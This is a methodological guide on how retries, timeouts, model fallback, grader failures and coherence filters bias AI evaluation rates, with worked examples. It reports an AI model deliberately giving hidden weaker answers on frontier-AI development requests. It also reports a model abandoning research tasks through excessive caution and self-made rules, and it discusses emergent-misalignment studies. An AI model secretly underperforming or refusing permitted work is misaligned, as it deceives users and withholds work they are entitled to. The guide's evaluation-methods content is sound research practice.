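Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability r, and its answer, when it gives one, shows the behaviour with probability q. The first attempt shows the behaviour with probability (1 − r)q. If the harness retries after each refusal, up to k times, the sample ends without an answer only if the model refuses all k + 1 times. When attempts are independent, that has probability r^(k+1), so the measured rate is

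(1 − r^(k+1)) × q

With r = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the rate almost doubles after three retries:

| Retries allowed | Samples with an answer | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 30% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% |

The model is the same in every row. A user who asks once sees the behaviour 20% of the time, and a user who asks up to four times sees it 37.5% of the time. Someone looking for harmful instructions may well keep asking, so a safety study can have a good reason to measure the higher rate. Such a study should report the rate as "within four attempts" and allow every model the same number of attempts. In a capability study, the 40% in the last row may be the right target, because it is the model's rate when refusals are excluded.

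Retries also shrink the ratio between models' rates. If a second model refuses 90% of the time and has the same q, its rate is 4% on the first attempt and 13.8% after three retries. The ratio of the first model's rate to the second's therefore falls from 5 to 2.7.

The formula assumes that r is the same for every prompt. If the model always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the others, the overall refusal rate is still 50%, but retries change nothing and the measured rate stays at 20%. Real prompts fall between these two cases. As long as q is the same across prompts, variation in r can only weaken the effect of retries, so the formula gives the largest change they could make.

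Filter blocks are close to the "always" case. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that resubmitting a blocked request to the same model triggers the block again, because the content that caused it is still in the conversation. Model refusals vary more between attempts. A study with several repetitions per prompt can measure that variation without retries by estimating r for each prompt from the first attempt at each repetition and putting it into the formula.

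The formula also applies to any other retry that depends on the text of the response. Some harnesses repeat a call until the model returns valid JSON or a plain yes or no. With the two hedging models in *AMEL*, such a harness would have replaced each hedge with whatever firm answer the model eventually gave.

### Retrying timeouts

Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long. The behaviour appears in 10% of the short answers and 50% of the long ones, so the overall rate is 30%. All the short answers arrive, but 80% of the long ones time out. Out of 1,000 first attempts, 500 short answers and 100 long ones arrive, and 50 of each show the behaviour. The rate among the answers received is 100 in 600, or 16.7%.

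Retrying doesn't remove this bias. Each retry draws from the same mix of short and long answers and loses the same share of the long ones, so the rate stays at 16.7% however many retries the harness makes. But coverage rises from 60% to 97.4% after three retries, which makes the result look more trustworthy.

Retrying also makes the bounds misleading. Before any retries, the 400 missing responses put the full rate between 10% and 50%, a range that includes the true 30%. After three retries, only 26 samples are missing and the bounds are 16.2% and 18.8%, which exclude the true rate. The bounds are valid only if the lost responses still count as missing, but the retries have replaced most of them with short answers.

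The result is different if answer length depends on the prompt instead of chance. Suppose half of the prompts always get long answers, and 80% of those time out because the service is busy. Each retry then recovers more of the long answers, and the rate rises to 24.8% after three retries and eventually approaches 30%. But if the long answers time out because the limit is too short, they will time out again unless the limit is raised.

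### When a retry is safe

Write P(a) for the probability that the model writes answer a, f(a) for the chance that the attempt fails when it does, and F for the overall chance of failure. A harness that retries until it gets a response records answer a with probability

P(a) × (1 − f(a)) / (1 − F)

This equals P(a) for every answer only if f(a) is the same for all of them. In the timeout example, long answers should make up half of the results, but they make up 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or one sixth.

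A failure that depends only on the prompt does less harm, because each prompt that gets through still receives a fair answer. But if the harness stops after a few retries, the prompts that fail most often are the most likely to be missing from the results. Researchers can also rarely prove that a failure depended only on the prompt. It is therefore safest to retry freely only when the failure can't depend on the prompt or the answer. The log should always keep the first attempt's outcome, so that anyone can calculate the rate without retries.

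| Failure | Depends on the prompt? | Depends on the answer? | Retry freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slightly, if long prompts use up the allowance | No | Yes, until the call goes through |
| Server error | Rarely | Only if the model had been writing for a while | Yes, unless the same prompts keep failing |
| Dropped stream | Yes, through the length of the answer | Yes | No, though the bias is small if drops are rare |
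| Tool crash | Yes | Yes | No |

**Rate limits.** The service rejects the request before the model writes anything, so the answer can't be the cause. A service can also return the rate-limit status code, HTTP 429, when the caller hasn't exceeded a limit. Tech Trenches' blog post *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes about fifty minutes on 2 June 2026 when OpenAI's coding tool Codex returned this code because a broken rate limiter had flagged requests by mistake. That fault doesn't look related to content, so retrying would still have been safe.

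According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose traffic shows enough suspicious activity can temporarily lose access to the more cyber-capable models, and its requests then return a `cyber_policy` error. The whole organisation may lose access if it doesn't send an identifier for each of its users. In a study that mixes cybersecurity prompts with harmless ones, the cybersecurity prompts could therefore cause the harmless ones to fail. The missing samples then depend on the order of the run, and retrying doesn't help while the restriction lasts. The researcher should put the prompts in random order, stop the run when the error appears, and record which samples came after it.

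**Server errors.** Failures that cluster in time suggest an outage, while failures that cluster on particular prompts suggest that the prompts are the cause. Providers' status pages help to distinguish the two. For example, Tech Trenches reports that on 25 October 2026 Anthropic opened an incident on its status page that affected five of its models for half an hour. A researcher can safely retry calls that failed during such an incident. An error that comes after ten minutes of waiting is more suspect, because it may be a timeout reported as a server error.

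**Dropped streams.** Longer answers are more likely to fail because the connection stays open longer. If 1% of connections drop in each minute, a one-minute answer fails 1% of the time and a ten-minute answer fails 9.6% of the time. Suppose half of the answers take one minute and show the measured behaviour 10% of the time, while the other half take ten minutes and show it 50% of the time. Retrying every dropped call gives an overall rate of 29.1% instead of 30%. That error is small enough for many studies, but it grows with the drop rate and the difference in length. If the service stores finished responses, as OpenAI's background mode does, the harness can avoid the problem by fetching the same response again instead of having the model write a new one.

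**Tool crashes.** Agents often cause tool crashes themselves. Suppose an agent solves a task on 40% of its attempts, fails without crashing on 30%, and crashes its container on the other 30%, always on attempts that would have failed anyway. Counting crashes as failures gives a success rate of 40%. One retry after each crash raises it to 52%, and unlimited retries raise it to 57%. (This is the refusal formula with r = 0.3 and q = 0.57.) The assumption that crashed attempts would have failed anyway is realistic, since Anthropic concluded this about most of the agents that crashed at the tightest memory setting on Terminal-Bench.

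#### Comparing retried and unretried samples

After the run, the researcher should compare the results of samples that needed a retry with those that didn't. A difference suggests that failures were more common on some kinds of prompt, and the researcher should then check which ones. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the retries didn't bias the score. In the tool crash example, the samples that finish succeed 57% of the time whether or not they needed a retry, so the comparison shows no difference even though the score is 17 points too high. The same happens in the timeout example, where the success rate is 16.7% in both groups.

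The group of retried samples is also often small. If it has only 40 samples and the behaviour occurs in 5% of the others, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six or seven percentage points. A better test is to take the prompts whose first attempts failed and rerun them under conditions that remove the cause of the failure, such as a much longer time limit. The partial text and running times of the failed attempts also help show why they failed. If most of them stopped exactly at the time limit, the failures depended on length.

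### Retry settings in Inspect

Inspect has several retry settings, which can interact unexpectedly. The option `retry_on_error` runs a sample again after an error, once by default or up to a chosen number of times. UK AISI warns that this risks "distribution shift". It gives the example of an agent with a bug that only certain kinds of input trigger. Those inputs get more attempts, so they may have a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises checking afterwards that retried samples don't have significantly different results. This is the comparison described above, and it has the same limitation.

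Inspect's `retry_on_error` option covers sample errors in general, so a researcher who turns it on because the network is unreliable will also re-run samples in which the agent crashed its own container. To count those crashes as results, the researcher can leave `retry_on_error` off and turn on `score_on_error`, which scores a sample on whatever it had produced before the error. With both options on, Inspect scores only the final attempt, so the score doesn't reflect the earlier crashes.

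Refusals have their own setting, `retry_refusals`, which makes an agent retry the same step after a filter block. It defaults to three retries for the built-in agent `deepagent()` and none for `react()`. If the filter blocked calls at random half of the time and the task took one step, the behaviour rate in the refusal example would be 37.5% with `deepagent()` and 20% with `react()`.

The option `fail_on_refusal`, which turns a block into a sample error, can cause unintended retries. UK AISI notes that `retry_on_error` treats a refusal like any other error. So if a researcher sets `fail_on_refusal` to make blocks visible and `retry_on_error=3` to handle network faults, Inspect will also rerun the blocked samples. With `retry_refusals=3` as well, a one-step sample fails only after 16 blocks in a row. A prompt with a 90% chance of a block on each attempt would then get an answer 81.5% of the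 time.

Another tool, `eval_set()`, runs a group of evaluations and repeats those that end with an error. It re-runs the samples that had errors, including those that `score_on_error` has already scored, so the researcher should save the log of the first pass before starting another. The command `eval-retry` also re-runs only the failed samples. UK AISI recommends it for temporary problems such as rate limits, with fewer simultaneous connections if necessary.

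The effect of these settings also depends on the agent's code. An agent from outside Inspect that catches every error around its API calls can suppress the refusal error and continue, but only if it runs in the same process as Inspect. If it runs in a sandbox, the sample fails regardless.

### Fallback as a retry on another model

With fallback, the retry goes to a different model. Write b for the share of samples that the requested model's classifiers decline. If the substitute answers all of them, the measured rate is

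(1 − b) × p_A + b × p_B

where p_A is the requested model's rate on the samples it answered and p_B is the substitute's rate on the samples it took over. The result is a mixture of two models' rates on two different sets of prompts, and it doesn't describe either model.

The effect can be very large in some subjects. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the model scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it declined and 55.56% when those questions counted as failures. Counting them as failures moved the model from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

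If Vals AI scored the same run in two ways, the two GPQA scores also show roughly how much of the test each model did. The headline score is 93.18%, and Fable 5 got 55.56% of all questions right, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered the other 37.62%. Opus therefore answered between 37.62% and 44.44% of the questions, and Fable 5 was right on between 89% and 100% of those it answered itself. Fable 5 looks strong on those, but the headline score also includes Opus's answers to around two fifths of the test.

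The formula can also expose inconsistent figures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These rates imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted. But the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, and if all of those had been diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, though the 15% and 35% may count different things.

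Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by an index of several tests, runs Claude models with fallback on. In its June post on Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across the index and on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus got about 45% of the diverted questions right, it contributed about four points to Fable 5's score. Counting those questions as wrong would lower the score to around 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

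Some of Artificial Analysis's labels name the fallback model and others don't. One June post lists "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback, 60)", while a July post lists "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)". The September post on Fable 5.1 lists only effort settings beside the scores, but mentions in the text that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. That figure can't be compared with the 8% of tasks in June, because tasks differ greatly in length. The most useful label names the substitute and gives the share of samples it answered.

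#### How fallback works for Claude models

Anthropic's API can switch models within a single call if the researcher adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request, either `"default"` or a list of up to three models. If a classifier declines the request, the API runs it on the next model and returns one response. Refusals that the model writes as ordinary text, rate limits and server errors don't trigger the switch.

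The default setting is a poor choice for research. Anthropic picks the substitute model according to the category of the block, doesn't publish the routing for each model, and may change its recommendations. Two runs a month apart could therefore use different substitutes. Naming the substitute avoids this, but if that model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so b depends partly on how busy the service is.

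Two models can also write different parts of the same response. When a classifier stops a streamed response partway through, the substitute model continues from the first model's text. When the request isn't streamed, the substitute starts again without seeing that text. Researchers who write their own retry code have to choose between these approaches. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* allows a retry to repeat the original request or to add the partial output for the second model to continue. Responses written by two models should have their own category in the log, because their scores don't measure either model alone.

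Once a conversation has switched to the substitute model, Anthropic can keep sending it there for about an hour, a practice it calls sticky routing. If a classifier declines turn three of a ten-turn conversation, the substitute may write turns three to ten, including turns that no classifier would have stopped. The routing is "best-effort", so the requested model may also return at any point.

Sticky routing might affect repeated prompts too. The API recognises a conversation by a hash of its opening part (a short code calculated from the text). Anthropic doesn't explain whether two repetitions of the same prompt within an hour count as one conversation. If they do, a block on the first repetition would send the others straight to the substitute. You could see this in the log, because `usage.iterations` would have an entry for the substitute and none for the requested model.

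Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the API blocks the request unless the developer opts in to fallback, while some other interfaces switch models automatically and don't let the user turn this off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and one of the harnesses used to evaluate Fable 5, recorded the switch in a separate log event. If an agent divides its work among subagents, only the subagent whose request is blocked changes model, so one task can involve both models at the same time.

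#### Keeping track of the switch

In Inspect, the `fallback_models` option turns on fallback. The output's `model` field then gives the name of the model that answered, and its `fallback` field gives the names of both models. Inspect counts each sample's switches in `model_fallbacks` and shows the total in the `fallbacks` column of its samples table. That total includes switches by subagents and the grader, so when it is above zero, the researcher has to check the model names to see whether the model under test changed.

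The option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Azure or in batch mode, Inspect ignores it and gives a warning. The same configuration can therefore produce a score that mixes models on one platform and a single model's score on another.

It's less clear whether the response includes the reason for the block. UK AISI says that the API doesn't report the refusal category when the substitute succeeds. The example response in Bricken and colleagues, from June 2026, is consistent with this, because its marker for the switch lists only the two models. In Anthropic's current documentation, the marker also has a `trigger` field with the category. Turns under sticky routing have no marker, and so no category. Researchers who need the category should save the raw response, because a harness written for the earlier format may discard the new field.

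The cleanest design is to run the requested model without fallback, record each block, and then send only the blocked samples to the substitute as separate attempts. A single run then gives the requested model's score, the combined score of both models, and the share of samples each one handled.

### Substitution without notice

A researcher can account for a switch only if there is some sign of it, but in at least two cases developers changed responses without telling every caller.

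In February 2026, OpenAI was routing some requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the policy, but at the time only a test version of one client notified users, and OpenAI expected the others to follow within days. The checks applied mostly to accounts, not single requests, so ordinary coding requests from an account that had triggered them could also be rerouted. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, then turned on the logs and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the `model` field. This is one person's report, but it matches OpenAI's statement that the logs show which model responded.

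Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests for help with developing frontier language models. Under the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not switch to another model. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian trade press article, the possible methods included changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and adjusting the model's parameters.

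Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. The system card's changelog confirms that a fallback to an Opus model replaced the first version. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson called the hidden measures a mistake and denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage its users' work.

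Rerouting changed the model's name in the log, so a harness that compares the requested model with the answering one would have caught it. Hidden weakening would have left the requested model's name, a normal stop code and a plausible answer, so an outsider had little chance of detecting it without Anthropic's disclosure. The 0.03% figure is an average over all traffic, and a study of how well models build training systems could have had most of its prompts affected.

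Announced or accidental changes can damage a study just as much. DeepSeek retired V4 Pro on 14 September 2026 and planned to send every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` to the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's blog post *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), published four days earlier. A researcher who ran a study on 12 September and retried the failed calls on 15 September would have mixed two models under one name. Researchers should therefore retry failed calls as soon as possible after the original run and check for any difference between early and late attempts.

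The opinion article *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) describes two problems that Anthropic acknowledged. In 2025, a routing error grew from 0.8% of requests to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's traffic. In 2026, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium. Researchers can prevent the second problem by setting the effort explicitly in every request, but to catch the first they need a way to notice when answers get worse.

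Sending a fixed set of control prompts at the start, middle and end of a run can reveal changes during the run, but only large ones. With 200 control prompts and 90% accuracy, two rounds can differ by about six points through chance alone. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server and accuracy on those falls by ten points, overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, which the control prompts would almost certainly not detect. The control prompts also have to cover the study's own subject, because a restriction on one subject won't affect prompts about another.

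Running the control prompts on a second platform can help locate a fault. Tech Trenches notes that two of the three bugs Anthropic described in September 2025 never reached Bedrock. For those two, a difference between the platforms would have pointed to Anthropic's servers rather than the model.

Worse answers do not prove that there is a hidden restriction, though. The Russian article reports that Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. Anthropic's spokesperson attributed complaints about unfinished work to excessive caution, meaning that the model follows its own self-made rules too strictly, and said that models without the latest training changes did the same. In further tests, different instructions and a different harness could reduce the early stops. A researcher who suspects a restriction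 should therefore try the same tasks with changed instructions before blaming the provider, and log those runs as a separate condition.

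## Handling answers the grader could not score

A complete response can still end up without a score. The grader's call may fail, the grader may decline to judge harmful text, or it may reply with something the harness can't read as a verdict. The response is already in the log, so these losses are easier to repair than timeouts. They are also easier to miss, because the record of the model's own call looks normal.

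### Verdicts, errors and unscored results

Inspect uses the name "scorer" for the code that turns a response into a score, whether it applies a simple rule or calls a grader model. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives a scorer three main ways to record what happened:

- It can return a verdict, which counts in the denominator whether the answer was right or wrong.
- It can raise an error. Inspect records the error with the sample, which then has no score and stays out of the denominator.
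- It can return an unscored result, for example when the grader replied but gave no readable verdict. Inspect leaves this out of the denominator too, but keeps the reason and the grader's reply.

UK AISI illustrates this with four samples. The accuracy depends on when the third sample's error occurred and on the option `score_on_error`:

| Sample | What happened | Error during scoring | Error while the model was working, with `score_on_error` on |
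|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Error | Left out | 0 |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict | Left out | Left out |
| Accuracy | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The last column assumes that the partial work in sample 3 was incorrect. Neither accuracy covers all four samples. If samples 3 and 4 could each have been right or wrong, the accuracy over all four lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

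In the first case, Inspect reports two scored samples and one unscored sample. The sample with the error is in neither count, so the counts add up to three. A scorer can also return nothing, which is meant for samples outside its scope, and Inspect leaves those samples out of its counts. A custom scorer that returns nothing whenever its grader fails will therefore hide those failures.

If the model ignores the requested answer format, Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark the answer incorrect and add the reason `invalid_response_format`. If the grading model ignores its own format, Inspect's built-in model graders return an unscored result with the reason `grader_failed`. This makes sense because following instructions is part of the model's task, while the grader's mistakes are not evidence about the model.

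According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, the built-in scorer `math()`, which checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, marks an answer incorrect without giving a reason if the comparison exceeds its time limit. Correct answers that are slow to compare, such as very long expressions, could therefore lower a model's measured accuracy.

### Labels and repetitions that disappear

Inspect has one label for "incorrect" and another for "no answer", which covers empty responses and refusals that the scorer detects. Before it calculates any ordinary metric, Inspect averages the repetitions of each prompt. This converts both labels to 0 by default, so a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer.

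UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* warns that the averaging step runs even when each prompt has only one repetition, and that it converts any text it doesn't recognise to 0. A scorer that returns "pass" for every right answer would therefore report an accuracy of 0%, unless the researcher supplies a conversion rule for both the averaging step and the metric. The error would be harder to notice if the scorer returned the standard label for most right answers and "pass" for a few, because the reported accuracy would be only slightly too low.

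Averaging repetitions also hides unscored results. If a prompt is run twice and one response is correct but the other is unscored, the prompt's average is 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored sample and no unscored ones. In a study that runs 200 prompts five times each, the grader could fail on 800 of the 1,000 responses, and the summary would still show 200 scored samples and none unscored, as long as one response to each prompt was scored.

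The average can also be wrong. Suppose two of a prompt's five responses are harmful and the grader refuses to judge both. Averaging the three harmless ones gives a harm rate of 0% instead of 40%, and the prompt still counts as scored.

The log keeps the result of each repetition, so researchers should count failures there. The summary is less reliable because Inspect can drop the reasons when they differ between repetitions, and it keeps only the first repetition's metadata. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes the metric `frequency()`, which uses the scores before averaging to report the share of each label. This keeps "no answer" separate from "incorrect", but the metric still leaves out unscored results.

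### Grading the stored response again

When grading fails, the safest repair is to grade the same response again. Inspect's `retry_on_error` option can instead rerun the whole sample if the grader's call fails with an error that reaches the scorer, so the model under test writes a new answer. If the grader returns an unreadable verdict, Inspect doesn't rerun the sample or call the grader again.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the grader fails to score half of the harmful ones and none of the others. The harmful rate among scored responses is then 100 in 900, or 11.1%, with 100 responses missing. If the harness generates new responses for those samples until every one has a score, the rate is still 11.1%, as with retried timeouts, but no responses appear to be missing. A second grader that can judge the 100 stored responses would recover the true rate of 20%.

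The command `inspect score` applies a scorer to a stored log without calling the model under test. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the command adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, which is the better choice because it keeps the first grader's failures in the record. With the option `--no-score`, the run only collects responses and the researcher grades them afterwards, so a grader error can't cause a new answer.

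Repeated grading can still introduce a smaller bias. Asking the same grader until it gives a readable verdict favours whichever verdict it tends to state clearly. If the grader discusses borderline harmful responses at length but otherwise writes a plain "harmless", repeated attempts will collect too many "harmless" verdicts. Using a second grader for the failures avoids this, but the second grader may be stricter or more lenient than the first. The researcher should therefore have it grade a random sample of the responses the first grader did score, to see how often the two agree.

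Some studies use several graders on every response. Inspect can combine their verdicts by taking the most common one ("mode") or by requiring more than half to agree ("majority"). If four graders split evenly, "majority" leaves the response unscored. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* also describes a "collect" setting that keeps every grader's verdict. This setting is the most useful for finding failures, because a combined verdict may rest on a single grader if the others refused. Even when graders agree, they may be wrong, since they may make the same mistakes.

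### Graders that refuse or misjudge

Graders can fail on the material that a safety study needs them to judge. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model and used Claude to score its answers on a general benchmark. On two of the six safety questions, Claude's API returned the stop reason `refusal` whatever the answer was. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, without any note in the report. The researchers later found the same failure in all eight of the project's previous results files for that benchmark.

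The two questions were missing for all six models, so no model gained from an easier set. But the category average was already based on very few questions, and the missing ones may have been the most sensitive. Asking Claude to grade them again wouldn't have helped, because the refusals depended on the question. The researchers now print the number of scored questions beside each average and count the grader's refusals for each model.

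Some researchers use the grading prompt to try to prevent refusals. The prompt in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) includes the instruction "you are not allowed to refuse yourself!" This may reduce refusals by the grader model, but it can't switch off a separate classifier. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety study of African languages, found in early experiments that safety training limited many models' use as judges, particularly in languages with little training data.

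Long responses can also cause grading failures, though there is less published evidence of this. A longer response takes up more of the grader's context window, and a grader that reasons before it answers may reach its output limit before it gives a verdict. Researchers can check for this by comparing the lengths of scored and unscored responses.

#### Verdicts that are readable but wrong

A grader can return a readable verdict every time and still miss all the cases a study is looking for. *PowerBench* compared its grader with human annotators on 60 responses. Six were marked harmful by most annotators, and the grader marked none. The grader agreed with the majority on 90% of responses, but its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it caught, was 0%. With only six harmful cases, the true sensitivity could be as high as about 39%, which would still be too low for a study of harmful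 responses. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the six are open to dispute.

UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends that studies comparing systems with a model grader start with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger grader. If only 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 will include about two harmful ones, so, as with missed refusals, the researcher also needs to check responses that are likely to be harmful.

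When a study finds only a few cases, a person can read all of them. Menezes and colleagues used a phrase search to detect refusals of 218 harmful requests, and it left six responses unflagged. The researchers read the six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure, which lowered the measured harmful rate from 2.8% to 0.46%.

The choice of grader can change a result far more than how unreadable verdicts are handled. Kashif and colleagues asked four models whether Llama's refusals were biased. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, flagged 98.4% of the refusals as biased in one set of prompts and 98.9% in the other. In each set, the code couldn't read its verdict on one refusal, which the study counted as unflagged. Excluding that refusal would have raised both figures to 100%. Mistral flagged 1.6% and 0% of the same refusals. The wording of the grading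 prompt can also matter. Menezes and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which changing the prompt, but not the grader, moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points.

#### Measuring the grader's indecision

A grader has to write a single verdict even when it gives several verdicts similar probabilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) avoids this by using the probabilities that the grader assigns to its possible first tokens. It adds the numeric mass, which is the total probability of all valid scores from 0 to 100, to the probability of a token that means "the model refused". If the sum is below 0.25, the study excludes the response from the main analysis and reports it separately. Otherwise, it records a refusal if the refusal token's probability is greater than the numeric mass, and a score if it isn't.

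For example, a grader might put 15% of its probability on valid scores, 5% on the refusal token and 80% on other words, such as the start of an explanation. The first two total 20%, which is too low, so the response is unscored. With 30% on valid scores and 5% on the refusal token, it would get a score. The cut-off is lenient, since a response can get a score even if the grader would usually have written something else. But the rule is explicit, and it separates responses the grader could not score from those where the model refused. It requires access to token probabilities, which not every API provides.

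### Leaving out answers of low quality

Researchers sometimes exclude responses that are too confused to interpret, even though the grader scored them without difficulty. A prominent example is research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites their rates of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

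Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, set out the filtering in detail. One grading prompt scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well it fits human values, and another scores it from 0 to 100 for coherence. The code then works in this order:

1. In the experiments on insecure code, it removes answers that consist mostly of Python code.
2. It removes answers with a coherence score of 50 or below.
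3. It removes answers without a numerical alignment score. These include answers that the alignment grader labelled as code or as a refusal.
4. It counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

The third step would remove any answer that the grader refused to score, along with the model's refusals.

The coherence rule exists because nonsense can get a low alignment score without expressing anything harmful. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) says that the rule also excludes refusals that score low on alignment. That seems doubtful, because a polite refusal is usually coherent. The study prompts the grader only for a number, with no option to label a refusal, so a refusal with a low alignment score could count as misaligned.

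#### How many answers the filter removes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data to see whether that alone would produce misaligned answers. One dataset contained unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other had scatological themes. The researchers collected 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 for each dataset:

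| | Aesthetic preferences | Scatological themes |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 918 | 1,039 |
| Share excluded | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| Misaligned and coherent | 54 | 47 |
| Rate among coherent answers | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| Rate among all answers | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The filter removed almost a quarter of one model's answers and about an eighth of the other's. The models' rates differ by 1.4 points among coherent answers but by 0.6 points among all answers. Both comparisons use the same numerators, 54 and 47 answers, and only the denominators change.

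Studies describe the denominator differently. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) excludes code, refusals and incoherent answers, and divides by the number of answers left. Nadaf says an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Read literally, that rule counts incoherent answers as not misaligned and keeps them in the denominator.

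#### Scores that fall on the cut-off

Nadaf also keeps an answer with a coherence score of exactly 50, while Dubiński and colleagues remove it. This difference can matter because graders tend to give round numbers. Nadaf found that the grader used only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly reflects how often the grader gave one particular score. If 8% of answers score exactly 30, changing "below 30" to "30 or below" adds eight percentage points to the rate.

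Gupta and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same answers with different graders and different rules for scores on the boundary. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise the alignment prompt for including the words "I am worried it might be harmful", which could push scores down. They conclude that differences between published rates may come from the scoring as much as from the models, and the range supports this for any gap of a few points.

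Other criticism concerns the training and is not evidence for or against the coherence filter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used the same filter and reproduced emergent misalignment. Further training had appeared to reverse the misalignment rapidly, but they found that this effect largely disappeared when the harmless training answers were as short as the harmful ones.

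#### What the filtered rate measures

The filtered rate is the share of coherent, conversational, non-refusing answers that are misaligned. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether training changed the views a model expresses, rather than damaged its ability to write. It doesn't measure the share of all answers that are harmful, which is what a user would experience. It also excludes harmful code, which the insecure-code models learned to write in training.

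Comparing models is harder, because fine-tuning can change coherence as well as alignment. Suppose model A gives 950 coherent answers out of 1,000, of which 57 are misaligned, and model B gives 500, of which 40 are misaligned. B looks worse among coherent answers, at 8% against 6%, but A is worse over all answers, at 5.7% against 4%. As with refused questions, the filter leaves a different set of answers for each model, and the excluded answers are too confused to give much evidence of what they would have expressed if coherent.

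Incoherence does not make a model safe. *AfriGuard* grades safety and language quality separately, and doesn't treat a response as safe merely because it is too incoherent to be harmful. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which measures how strongly steering vectors change a model's behaviour, reports coherence as a separate result and never uses it to exclude a setting. In one of its tests, the behaviour score rose to 0.995 at a steering strength of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, where the outputs had collapsed. A reader who saw only the behaviour score might conclude that stronger steering had made the model behave normally again.

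Researchers who need a quality filter can follow the same practice and report each model's share of coherent answers beside the filtered rate. They should fix the cut-off, and the rule for scores that fall exactly on it, before the run. They can then recalculate the rate at cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70 from the scores already in the log. Dubiński and colleagues raised their cut-off to 99 for one prompt variant, which keeps only answers with a perfect coherence score, so the rates for that variant aren't comparable with the others.

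## Calculating a rate when some responses are missing

A study that logs every outcome, sets sensible limits and repairs its grading failures will usually still have some planned samples without a score. The researcher then has to choose how to calculate the rate, and each method assumes something different about the missing responses. The methods below use the same example, in which two models each get 1,000 prompts:

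| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing responses | 20 | 150 |
| Scored responses | 980 | 850 |
| Responses showing the behaviour | 80 | 60 |
| Answered-only rate | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Lowest possible rate | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Highest possible rate | 10.0% | 21.0% |

B looks slightly better on the answered-only rate, but it lost more than seven times as many responses as A.

### Worst-case bounds

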